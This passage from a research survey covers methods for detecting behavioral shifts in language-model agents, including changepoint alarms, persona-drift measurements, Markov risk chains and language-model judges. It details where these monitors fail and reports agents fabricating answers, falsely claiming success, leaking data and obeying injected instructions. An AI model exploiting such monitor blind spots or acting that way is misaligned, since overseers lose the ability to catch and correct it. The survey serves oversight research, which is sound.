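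This result suggests that the early part of a run contains some information about whether the run will fail. But PrefixGuard only has to rank four attempts at the same problem, whereas an alarm has to compare a single run's score with a threshold. PrefixGuard's score also combines the states with other signals, so the states may not account for the whole gain.

In a further experiment, the researchers steered two base models toward the transitions of their reasoning versions. The steered models solved 22% to 60% of the problems that the base models had failed eight times in a row. The base models didn't get another eight attempts, so some of these successes may be luck. Smoothing was impossible during live generation, so the researchers used the state whose average activations were nearest to the current ones. This rule ignores the information about earlier steps that the forward filter would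 use. The researchers don't report how often this rule agrees with the smoothed states, and they don't claim that their findings apply to agents or tool use.

### Changes of persona in long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a coding assistant keeps its usual manner over much longer tasks. When asked about its favorite programming language in a new chat, a model may say that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding, the same model may answer "Python" and explain why.

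To measure this without disturbing the session, they copied the conversation at a chosen step, asked the question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. They asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. The *drift gap* is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

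Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on snapshots of one session of 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. They then looked for the onset in four Claude models by taking snapshots much closer together near the start of the session. The table shows the gaps at five of the eight steps they tested.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
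| 1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

Each gap compares 25 answers with 25 others, and most of the confidence intervals for the first three models extend about 0.4 either way. The models still clearly differ, since Sonnet 4.5 had already changed at the first step, Sonnet 4.6 changed between steps 5 and 25, and Opus 4.1 never showed a comparable change. The snapshots are too far apart to show whether Sonnet 4.6 changed within one step or across all 20.

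Ding and colleagues followed one model, Sonnet 5, through 57 sessions from 29 donors and found no session in which the gap showed a clear upward trend or a later jump. The gap was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. It stayed about the same across 169 compactions, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. A monitor that used the first few hundred steps of a session as its healthy baseline would therefore have included the change in that baseline.

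In the 23-model comparison, every model read a session that a Claude model had produced, so the test shows how a model responds to such a record, not how it changes during its own work. Unrelated real sessions and a shuffled version of the same session produced about the same gap, which suggests that the gap comes from reading real agent work in general rather than from a gradual build-up. The measured gap depends on the judge. In the 57 sessions, it averaged 0.17 with the main judge and −0.12 with another, although every judge agreed on which models changed more.

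Measures that need no judge support part of the finding. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Claude models followed the format 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. This included Opus 4.1, whose persona score had hardly changed. Whether a monitor detects a mode therefore depends on which behavior it measures. When the models were using tools, however, the real session helped them choose the right arguments for their next tool call, probably because it contained details of the task.

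### A sharp threshold and a sudden change

Agents can also lose track of the task itself. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) gave agents simulated tasks, such as moving objects between rooms and containers in the right order. They varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and always failed with 20 or more. In a finer scan, its success rate dropped at about 14 things, compared with about 10 for Llama-3 70B and 19 for GPT-4o mini.

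Song and Cai compare this collapse to water boiling. It is sharp partly because of the experiment's design. Each size in the main experiment was double the one before, and they chose the object-moving task for detailed study partly because its success rate had dropped steeply in a pilot. But even a perfectly sharp threshold between easy and hard tasks would not show that anything sudden happens within a run.

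An agent's success rate can drop sharply as tasks get harder even if mistakes build up steadily within each run. Suppose an agent's picture of the world gains one mistake every five steps, and a 40-step task fails at the tenth mistake. The agent finishes with eight mistakes and succeeds. If a slightly harder task produces a mistake every four steps, the agent reaches the tenth at the last step and fails, so the success rate drops from 100% to zero. The success rate can also decline smoothly when every failure is abrupt, for example if agents fall suddenly into loops and harder tasks make this slightly more likely.

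Only evidence from within runs can show the change itself. Song and Cai's agents kept a written record of their simulated world, and the researchers compared it with the true state at every step. In the object-moving task, Haiku 4.5's record was 84% accurate three steps before its first invalid action, 68% two steps before, 51% one step before, and 39% at the invalid action. Accuracy fell similarly in the other tasks and with the other model they tested.

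These figures are averages over many failing runs, so the apparently gradual decline could come from sudden drops at different times. The averages would be the same if every run fell from 90% to 35% accuracy in a single step, and 11%, 40%, 71% and 93% of the runs had fallen by those four points. To tell whether individual runs decline gradually or suddenly, researchers would have to plot them separately or line them up at the step where each began to fail.

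In 71% to 78% of the failing runs near the threshold, the record became unreliable before the agent took an invalid action, typically two steps before. The invalid action came first in at most 3%. A monitor that could check the record would therefore detect the failure slightly earlier than one that waited for an invalid action. Outside a simulation, the monitor would rarely have access to the true state, but it could check parts of it, such as whether a file exists. Song and Cai measured this lead time only in runs that failed, so their measurements don't provide a false-alarm rate.

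### Temporary shifts

Some changes of mode reverse, by themselves or after an intervention. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a small model, GPT-4o mini, its own output for 30 steps. He inserted text in each run and later checked whether the output had moved to a different cluster of similar texts. Inserting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster from a matching run without inserted text. But 35% of pairs with no inserted text also ended in different clusters, because the model chooses its words partly at random.

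Lasting changes were harder to produce. When the loop kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved 36% of runs out of their original cluster and kept them out until the end. When it kept the whole history, inserting 400 tokens had this effect on about half of runs, and inserting 1,500 had it on 75% to 80%. Whether a shift lasts can therefore depend on what the agent's software keeps in the context window.

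Given these results, a test that plants shifts to check an alarm should count a shift only if it persists, and should compare the disturbed run with undisturbed copies. Kaplanski also found that the text measured immediately after an insertion consisted largely of the inserted words. An alarm that went off then could be detecting the attacker's text before the agent's behavior had changed.

The change of persona in coding sessions was reversible too. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it is an AI assistant without preferences and showed it how to answer briefly. In ten sessions, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. An exchange of the same form about converting units raised it only to 2.00, so the content of the reminder mattered. But the reminder nearly gives the model the answers that the judge rewards, so it is less clear that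 it restored the model's behavior more generally. On output formats that the reminder hadn't demonstrated, it worked no better than the exchange about units.

### Modes present from the first step

Some modes may have no onset within a run because they are present from the first agent step, as Sonnet 4.5's change of persona was. The wording of a task could also put an agent in a particular mode from the start. For example, an agent might complete 16% of the graded items in a set of hard coding tasks when the user presents them as work for a client, but only 10% when the user presents them as a practice exercise.

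The task description is in the agent's context before its first action. If the agent performs worse from the start, a detector that compares later steps with earlier ones has no change to detect.

The difference is also too small to detect quickly. Suppose a CUSUM is given both completion rates and updated after each graded item. The average evidence for the lower rate would be 0.015 nats per item, so with a threshold that allows one false alarm per 1,000 items, it would take about 460 items to detect the lower rate. Comparing the two descriptions directly would take about 490 items under each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A developer can collect that much data before releasing a model, but a monitor can't collect it during one task.

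Models also differ from each other in lasting ways. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyzed a sample of 27,803 agent trajectories from a set of 345,667 produced by 80 models. They tested 318 features of the agents' actions and language, and kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. They then reduced these to six traits, such as how much an agent plans and how much it talks. A monitor could mistake a difference in traits between models for a change of mode within a run. If a provider replaces the model behind an agent, the new model may look abnormal from its first step when compared with the old model's baseline.

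### Matching the method to the change

The cases above call for different detectors, and one case can belong in more than one row of the table.

| Type of change | Examples | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Accepting planted misinformation; starting to repeat a failed edit | Forward filter if the new mode is known, otherwise a changepoint alarm |
| Gradual | Possibly, losing track of the state of a task | Comparison with a fixed baseline; direct checks of the agent's record |
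| Reversible | Persona after a reminder; a brief response to inserted text | Switching model that allows a return, with a minimum duration before an alarm |
| Present from the start | Sonnet 4.5's change of persona; worse work under one description of a task (hypothetical) | Comparison with other runs, or with the same task under a different description |

Detecting a gradual change requires a baseline that does not move with the agent. Suppose the failure rate starts at a healthy 10% and rises by one percentage point per step. After 40 steps, the average over the last ten is about 46%, far above the healthy rate but only ten points above the average for the ten steps before. That difference stays the same as the failure rate keeps rising, so a detector that keeps updating its baseline may never raise an alarm.

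When a behavioral change can reverse, the monitor's designer has to decide what the alarm is for. If an agent briefly follows an attacker's instruction and makes a payment, its return to normal work doesn't undo the payment, so the alarm should stay on. If the aim is to find out whether a reminder has worked, the monitor needs an estimate that can fall again, which the forward filter provides. A changepoint alarm can be restarted after the reminder, but its evidence then has to accumulate again from the start.

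Only detectors that learn their baseline from the same run miss a mode that is present from the start. In the earlier example of a looping agent that fails 60% of its actions, Bayesian online changepoint detection would find no change if the loop began at step 1. A CUSUM with a fixed healthy rate of 10% would still raise an alarm after about nine steps. An e-process, which tests whether the run as a whole is healthy, would take about four steps at a 5% false-alarm rate per run. E-processes are best suited to this case because there are no healthy steps to reduce the accumulated evidence.

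If a developer set the monitor's fixed baseline using only the practice version of the hypothetical coding tasks, a 10% completion rate would count as normal. Presenting the same tasks as client work would reveal the gap in completion rates, because it would provide a baseline that the mode had not affected.

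## Changepoint alarms tested on agents' observable behavior

Dubey's monitor, the source of several examples above, is a CUSUM alarm for language-model agents. The tests cover 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, including 770 runs in which the agents used real tools. The agents ran on three open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four are well behind today's best models, and agents that run on those may fail differently.

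### From prediction errors to an alarm

The monitor learns only from healthy runs, so its designer needs no examples of failure. After each step, a small neural network predicts the numbers that will describe the next step. A large prediction error means the agent did something healthy agents rarely do at that point.

The network is an *echo-state network*. Its internal connections are random and never change, and fitting adjusts only the final layer, which turns the network's state into a prediction. Fitting therefore takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, plus about 0.7 milliseconds to prepare the telemetry.

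The monitor treats the agent's text, its uncertainty about its words and its actions as three separate channels. In each channel, the *surprise* *q*ₜ is the largest squared prediction error among the channel's numbers, after dividing each error by its usual size in healthy runs. A CUSUM then adds up the surprise:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*(*q*ₜ) − *κ*)

Here *z*(*q*ₜ) is the surprise measured against its normal level and spread, and *κ* is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. The monitor's score is the largest of the three sums. If the monitor averaged all 43 numbers, a change in the four uncertainty numbers would barely register. In Dubey's simulations, the separate sums mattered more than the choice of network, and a conventional recurrent network with the same three sums outperformed the echo-state network.

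Unlike Page's CUSUM, this version has no model of behavior after the change, so Lorden's guarantee doesn't apply. The threshold comes from healthy runs, as described earlier, usually with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%.

### Detection by type of failure

Dubey inserted most of the failures at a known step. The table shows how many the monitor caught in nine datasets from real agents. Not every dataset contains every type of failure.

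| Planted failure | Share of failing runs caught |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document from a tool | 0% to 20% |

The alarm can also be fast. Dubey plots one run each for looping, tool errors, a changed goal and corrupted context, and in all four the alarm came one step after the problem began.

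The monitor is much worse at detecting faults in the content the agent works with. An agent that receives the wrong document can go on reading, summarizing and answering as usual. Similarly, on ATBench, the outside benchmark of unsafe runs, the monitor caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

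Better telemetry closed part of this gap. Dubey added nine measurements of the content of tool results, such as how closely a result resembles the query and whether its format is valid. Detection rose from 27% to 58% across 313 runs with planted content failures, and from 74% to 79% across 561 runs with behavioral failures. The extra measurements help only if the fault is visible in the recorded text. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible price, the monitor would need another source to detect the error.

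Dubey's abstract reports 71% detection at a 5% false-alarm budget and an AUROC of 0.872 in a sentence that begins with the 2,823 agent runs, but according to the body of the paper, both figures come from simulated telemetry. A program wrote the numbers for each step directly, including the signs of each failure, without using a language model.

Planted failures also make it unclear what an alarm has detected. A broken tool puts errors into the telemetry whether or not the agent changes its behavior. Even the planted loops may have been partly visible from outside the agent, since a separate check of tool results alone flagged 44% of them. The detection rates are therefore direct evidence that a changepoint alarm can detect a failure in a run, but weaker evidence that it can detect a change in the agent's own regime.

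### How many steps remain after onset

A CUSUM needs time to build up evidence, so it should do best on failures that last. Dubey measured this effect on 1,002 runs with planted failures, comparing the monitor with a memoryless detector that scores each step separately. The detector's score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is how far a step's numbers are from their healthy average, adjusted for how the numbers normally vary together.

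| Steps remaining after onset | How much more often the CUSUM monitor detected the failure |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

The CUSUM monitor caught 645 of the 1,002 failures. The memoryless detector caught 429, including 57 that the CUSUM monitor missed. Both missed 300. On two datasets of short runs, the memoryless detector had the higher AUROC (0.85 vs. 0.78 and 0.67 vs. 0.56). Across eight datasets, the two detectors' average AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. Accumulating evidence is therefore useful mainly when failing runs are long.

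The number of steps left after a failure begins also explains an apparent difference between models. On the same long research task, the monitor caught 57% of planted failures when the agent used a Qwen model and 38% when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Qwen runs typically continued for eight steps after the failure began, and the Gemini runs for four. Among failures with similar numbers of steps left, the monitor caught 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini. The monitor did equally well without the uncertainty channel, which is useful because some providers don't reveal how confident a model is in its words.

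### Failures from another research group

A monitor may do better on failures created by its own designer, so Dubey also tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built this dataset in *AgentForesight* by running teams of language-model agents on math, coding and open-ended questions. Some failures occurred naturally, and the researchers created others by corrupting one step of a successful run and letting the agents continue. Each failed run is labeled with its *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. For natural failures, language-model judges chose this step by majority vote.

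The monitor caught only 4.8% of these failures at the 5% budget, largely because 61% of the failing runs ended within three steps of the decisive error. When at least nine steps remained, it caught 51%, compared with 17% for the memoryless detector.

More time would not have solved the whole problem, because a decisive error doesn't always start a new regime. In one run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the right answer was Bolton, and the agent managing the team accepted it. This mistake made the run fail, but a team that is working correctly also accepts search results and writes up answers. AFTraj-2K therefore partly tests for errors that a regime-shift alarm isn't designed to catch, though operators still have to worry about them.

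A monitor that reads the content can do better. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to read the run so far after each step and decide whether to raise an alarm. On held-out runs, it raised false alarms on 2.4% of healthy runs and identified the exact decisive step in 59.5% of failing ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model without this training, identified the step in 54.0% of failing runs but raised false alarms on 43.2% of healthy ones.

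The trained model had learned from labelled failures produced in the same way as the test set, whereas Dubey's monitor had been given none. The trained model was also less reliable on open-ended tasks, where its F1 score for finding the exact step was 0.49, compared with 0.77 for math and 0.79 for coding. It must call a language model at every step, while Dubey's monitor needs less than a millisecond.

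### Planted failures and natural ones

Dubey also collected 30 runs without planting anything. To make failures more likely, Dubey ran the agents at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Eleven runs failed. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer. In three, it made up a count, and in one, its answer included material its sources did not support.

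The monitor, still calibrated for its original conditions, caught one of the three fabrications. Its AUROC on the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to score failing runs lower than healthy ones. One likely reason is that when an agent stops early, a high score has fewer steps in which to build up. Even after recalibration on healthy runs at the same temperature, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs. Dubey concludes that detections at such a high false-alarm rate are not evidence that the monitor could be deployed.

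These samples are so small that catching one fabrication out of three is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Dubey tried to settle the question with a preregistered study that required at least ten fabrications, but the agents produced only two in 55 runs, so the result was inconclusive.

Natural failures are still likely to be harder to detect. A planted loop or a broken tool changes many measurements at once. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that when an agent omits something, it still produces ordinary text and tool calls, so the shape of the run hardly changes. A made-up number can be just as hard to notice. In the natural fabrication that Dubey plots, the monitor's score stayed flat throughout. Detection rates for planted failures are therefore not a reliable forecast for natural ones.

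### Simple checks and a language-model judge

Some failures don't require a statistical alarm. A five-line program that checked whether the last step contained an answer caught all seven agents that stopped early, with no false alarms in the 30 runs. A simple rule can also detect some loops. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the software inserts a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row. Any change to a call's arguments restarts the count, so an agent that rewords its failing edit slightly each time would never trigger the reminder.

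Dubey compared the monitor with two checks on tasks in which the agent had to report a total. One recalculated the total from the tool results the agent received, and the other checked whether the agent had made every required tool call.

| Method | Failing runs caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
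| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

The monitor's false-alarm rate was more than three times the usual 5% limit. Dubey had written the checks after studying failures in these same runs, which favors the checks. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks still caught 54% of failures, or 93% when the check for required calls was included, and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs.

The two checks need no baseline or threshold, but they work only because a program can recalculate the answer and the calls the task requires are known. Few open-ended tasks meet these conditions. The checks also run only after the agent gives its final answer, so they can stop a wrong total from reaching the user but can't cut short a long run that has already failed.

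A third check tests during the run whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context. Of its 218 detections, 215 came within one step of onset. It caught no types of planted failure other than corrupted context and loops.

A language-model judge is more flexible. When Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 161 labelled prompts, it detected 54.8% of the failures (95% CI 44% to 65%), with a false-alarm rate of 5.2% (95% CI 2% to 13%). It detected all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases of corrupted context. The CUSUM monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same dataset, so combining the two methods could be useful.

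The judge's false-alarm rate applies to each judgment, so judging every step of a ten-step run would flag about 41% of healthy runs if the judge's errors were independent. Calling the judge only when the monitor's score looks suspicious requires fewer calls. Dubey simulated this with a hypothetical judge that detected 90% of failures and had a 2% false-alarm rate. The method kept 82% of the detections that came from judging every step, with 8% of the calls. With the real judge's measured rates, it kept only 43% of the detections.

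A newer model would probably judge better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the task is hard for other judges too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a study by Advani of agents that wrongly reported success on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The study tested five judges with five prompting strategies, and no combination reached an AUROC above 0.65.

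### Alarms whose memory fades with time

Dubey's CUSUM counts steps regardless of how long they take. Other monitors discount old evidence by elapsed time, for example by halving its weight every few minutes. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) showed that such an alarm can be useless at both fast and slow speeds.

The monitor in this study gives a coding agent a "frustration" score between 0 and 1. The score is a running total of errors and other signs of difficulty, and its name comes from a model of human emotion. The gap between the score and its resting level of 0.1 halves every 150 seconds, and the alarm is on whenever the score is at least 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 recorded coding runs of 25 to 59 actions each and varied only the time between actions.

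| Time between actions | Runs in which the alarm went off | Median number of actions with the alarm on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

With intervals of a second or less, the alarm stayed on once triggered, but with intervals of 150 seconds or more, exactly the same agent behavior never triggered it.

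The cause is a race between new evidence and decay. In one second, the score loses less than 0.5% of its height above the resting level, so even small additions pile up. In 60 seconds, it loses 24%. If an average action adds *r* to the score and the interval is Δ seconds, the two balance at the threshold when

*r* = (1 − 2^(−Δ/150)) × 0.6

where 0.6 is the distance from the resting level to the threshold. In these runs, *r* was between 0.015 and 0.036, which puts the changeover at intervals of roughly 6 to 13 seconds. The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but its prediction fell in the observed range for only 8 of the 20 runs. It uses an average, while real errors come in bursts.

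To rule out a quirk of the emotion model, Modgil repeated the test with a running total of errors that decayed at the same rate. Its alarm was also on constantly when actions came quickly, and never triggered when they were 60 seconds or more apart. A CUSUM that counted the same errors step by step gave identical alarms at every interval because its formula doesn't include time.

This CUSUM was not a good alarm either. Its allowance was 0.10 per action, which suits an agent that fails less than 10% of the time, but the error rates in these runs ranged from 9% to 64%, so the sum kept growing in most of them. Modgil reports 26 alarms, apparently the median per run, for runs that were mostly about 30 to 45 actions long. Counting in steps makes an alarm behave the same way in fast and slow deployments, but the baseline still has to be right.

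An agent's speed depends on the model and the software around it. Modgil timed 65 intervals in five live runs with a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. The median was 1.5 seconds and the longest was 16 seconds. Intervals this short would keep the fading alarm on almost constantly. An agent that waits for a person to approve each action could easily leave gaps of more than a minute, and the same alarm might then never go off.

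Modgil discovered the effect through a mistake in an earlier paper. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) had reported that agents became "frustrated" faster than they recovered, but the software had set the time between actions to zero, so the monitor's score never faded. None of its eight rules could lower the score either, even though the agents' text contained signs of recovery in 43 of 714 steps. The constant alarm therefore came from the monitor, not the agents. The later study kept the same rules, so its score could fall only as time passed.

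The later paper also has corrections. Modgil clarified how the live runs were timed, withdrew the interpretation of one correlation, and narrowed a claim that real coding agents work fast enough to keep the alarm on. A follow-up found that a commercial coding tool with more advanced models worked more slowly, and that its shorter sessions didn't produce enough evidence for the score to reach its maximum. The corrections don't affect the counts in the table, but 20 runs from one coding system can show only that the problem is possible and can't establish how many deployed monitors have it.

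### Level and edge triggers

The alarm in the table is a *level trigger*, which stays on at every step where the score is above the threshold. An *edge trigger* fires only when the score crosses the threshold from below. Modgil tested an edge trigger with the same threshold of 0.7 that could not fire again until the score fell below 0.5. This gap, called *hysteresis*, prevents a burst of alarms when the score hovers around 0.7.

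At intervals of a second or less, the edge trigger went off exactly once in every run, while the level trigger went off a median of 18 times. In a live run of 32 actions, the edge trigger went off once, as the score rose from 0.60 to 0.75, while the level trigger was on for 25 actions. A person receiving the alarms would clearly prefer the edge trigger, but a level trigger is more suitable for a program that blocks payments for as long as an agent seems hijacked.

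The edge trigger doesn't help when a slow agent's score never reaches the threshold. At 150 seconds or more, it too raised no alarms in any run. On the one run that people had labelled, its single alarm matched none of the actions that at least two of the three annotators had flagged for intervention.

The annotators barely agreed with each other, however. Following the same written instructions, they flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the run's 56 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Modgil measured their agreement on where to intervene at 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single run can't show that people always disagree this much, but it is a reason not to score an alarm by one person's opinion of when to intervene.

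### Moving baselines and repeated alarms

A healthy agent that keeps learning poses a different problem because its normal behavior changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested Shewhart's control charts on five language-model agents that exchanged facts about a changing world. With a fixed baseline, the chart repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents learned. A moving baseline of the latest 200 rounds largely prevented them.

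They then made one agent give useless answers at a rate that rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 rounds, the chart with the moving baseline raised several alarms. When it took 800 rounds, the baseline moved with the change and the chart mostly missed it. This is direct evidence from language-model agents that a moving baseline can hide a gradual change.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) examined the tradeoff between detection delay and repeated alarms. The agents were small neural networks in training, not language models. One agent told another which landmark to move to, and the pair earned a reward for getting close. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the researchers changed which landmark earned the reward. They compared three detectors that used each episode's total reward. The figures are averages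 over three runs.

| What the detector monitored | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed rewards | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Variability of the smoothed rewards | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| Raw rewards | 18,424 (detected in one of three runs) | 0 | 0 |

The detector with the shortest delay may not have detected the change. It had raised an alarm about once every 67 episodes before the change, so an alarm within about 100 episodes afterward would be likely even if the change had not affected the detector. The detector that monitored variability raised a false alarm only about once every 1,900 episodes, so its average delay of 251 episodes is unlikely to be due to chance. Its delay was similar, 262 episodes, when the researchers changed the landmarks' colors instead of the reward. For an agent monitor, too, a short delay is evidence of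 detection only if it is much shorter than the usual time between false alarms.

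## Models of an agent's action sequence

The alarms in the previous section respond to changes in an agent's telemetry. Another kind of monitor tracks the agent's past actions and estimates how likely the agent is to cause harm soon. An agent that has read a customer's private records is closer to leaking them than one that has not, even if both are working normally.

### From a run to a chain of states

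The designer first chooses a few named states and writes rules that assign every step to one of them. A simple model of data leaks could have three:

- *Clear*: the agent has not read any private data.
- *Exposed*: the agent has read private data but has not sent it to anyone.
- *Leaked*: the agent has sent private data to an outsider.

A program can work out the state from the log of tool calls. Leaked is an *absorbing state*, one that a run can never leave, because the agent can't recall a sent email.

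The designer then counts the transitions in recorded runs. Suppose agents took 500 steps from Clear, of which 100 led to Exposed, and 300 steps from Exposed, of which 30 led to Leaked. The estimated transition probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. If *u*ₕ is the probability of a leak within *h* steps, then *u*₀ is zero for both states, and

*u*ₕ(Exposed) = 0.1 + 0.9 *u*ₕ₋₁(Exposed)

*u*ₕ(Clear) = 0.8 *u*ₕ₋₁(Clear) + 0.2 *u*ₕ₋₁(Exposed)

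| Steps ahead | Probability of a leak from Clear | Probability of a leak from Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

If the alarm threshold is a 40% chance of a leak within five steps, the alarm goes off as soon as the agent reads private data. The designer can compute the table of probabilities in advance, so the live monitor only has to look up a number.

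Both probabilities approach 1 as the horizon grows, but only because this model has no state for finishing the task. *TraceToChain*, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, has one absorbing state for success and one for failure. If an Exposed agent finishes its task on 20% of steps and leaks data on 10%, the probability that it ever leaks is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one in three.

### Predicting data leaks

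*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a larger model of this kind. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, reading credentials puts a run at the elevated level, and a later irreversible network request moves it to violated.

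The data came from 357 runs in which Claude Sonnet worked on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted one chain to all the tasks, the risk of a violation within five steps was 46% from the mild level but only 30% from the critical level. The risk was higher from the mild level because mild states were especially common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each of four task types. The five-step risk from the mild level was 85% in communication tasks, while the risk in system administration and debugging was below 5% from every level.

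They tested the monitor on 72 new runs. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chains by task type | 94.7% (83% to 99%) | 11.8% (5% to 27%) |
| Language-model judge, one action at a time | 52.6% (37% to 68%) | 38.2% (24% to 55%) |
| Language-model judge with three recent actions | 57.9% (42% to 72%) | 47.1% (31% to 63%) |
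| Keyword rule | 44.7% (30% to 60%) | 55.9% (39% to 71%) |

The Markov monitor gave an average of 3.7 steps of warning. It flagged four of the 34 safe runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be twice the observed 12%. The comparison with the judges also favors the Markov monitor, because the judges had to decide whether the current action was a violation, not whether one was coming.

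The type of task could explain the whole result. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in every communication run and 80% of data-handling runs, but in only 3% to 4% of the others. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the runs so that the test set had a similar mix. With that mix, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before its first step would catch 36 of the 38 violations and flag four of the 34 safe runs, the same 94.7% and 11.8%. The test therefore doesn't show that following the agent's actions predicts violations more accurately than knowing the task type.

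Dhodapkar and Pishori found the best tradeoff at alarm thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5. In data-handling tasks, the fitted five-step risk was 56% to 67% from every state, so at those thresholds the monitor would flag any such run immediately, while it would never flag a debugging run.

The labels are also flawed because the rules that assign them look at which tools the agent used and not at what it sent. An agent that removed the private details before emailing a summary could still be labeled as committing a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate in communication tasks. The same rules define both the monitor's states and the outcome it predicts, so the test measures how well the monitor predicts the labels its own rules will assign.

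### Guarantees and the cost of caution

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) defines states with yes-or-no conditions. One of its examples is a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. Each combination of answers is a state, and an expert marks the unsafe ones.

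Like Ashwood and colleagues' model of mice, ProbGuard adds one imaginary transition from each state to every possible successor, so that

P(*j* | *i*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of observed transitions from *i* to *j*, *n*ᵢ is the total number from *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of possible successors. For a state with 184 observed transitions and four possible successors, a transition that never occurred would get a probability of 1/188. Impossible transitions, such as reaching the destination after a collision, keep a probability of zero.

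The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of remaining safe falls below a threshold. With enough recorded runs, this estimate has a *probably approximately correct* guarantee, meaning that it is very likely to be close to the true value. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would require between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving models and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household models. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs for each model, so the guarantee doesn't cover the monitors they tested. The guarantee also assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, so more data wouldn't protect against badly chosen states.

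In tests on simulated tasks, the household monitor checked an agent that used GPT-4o mini. When the probability of remaining safe was too low, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
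| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

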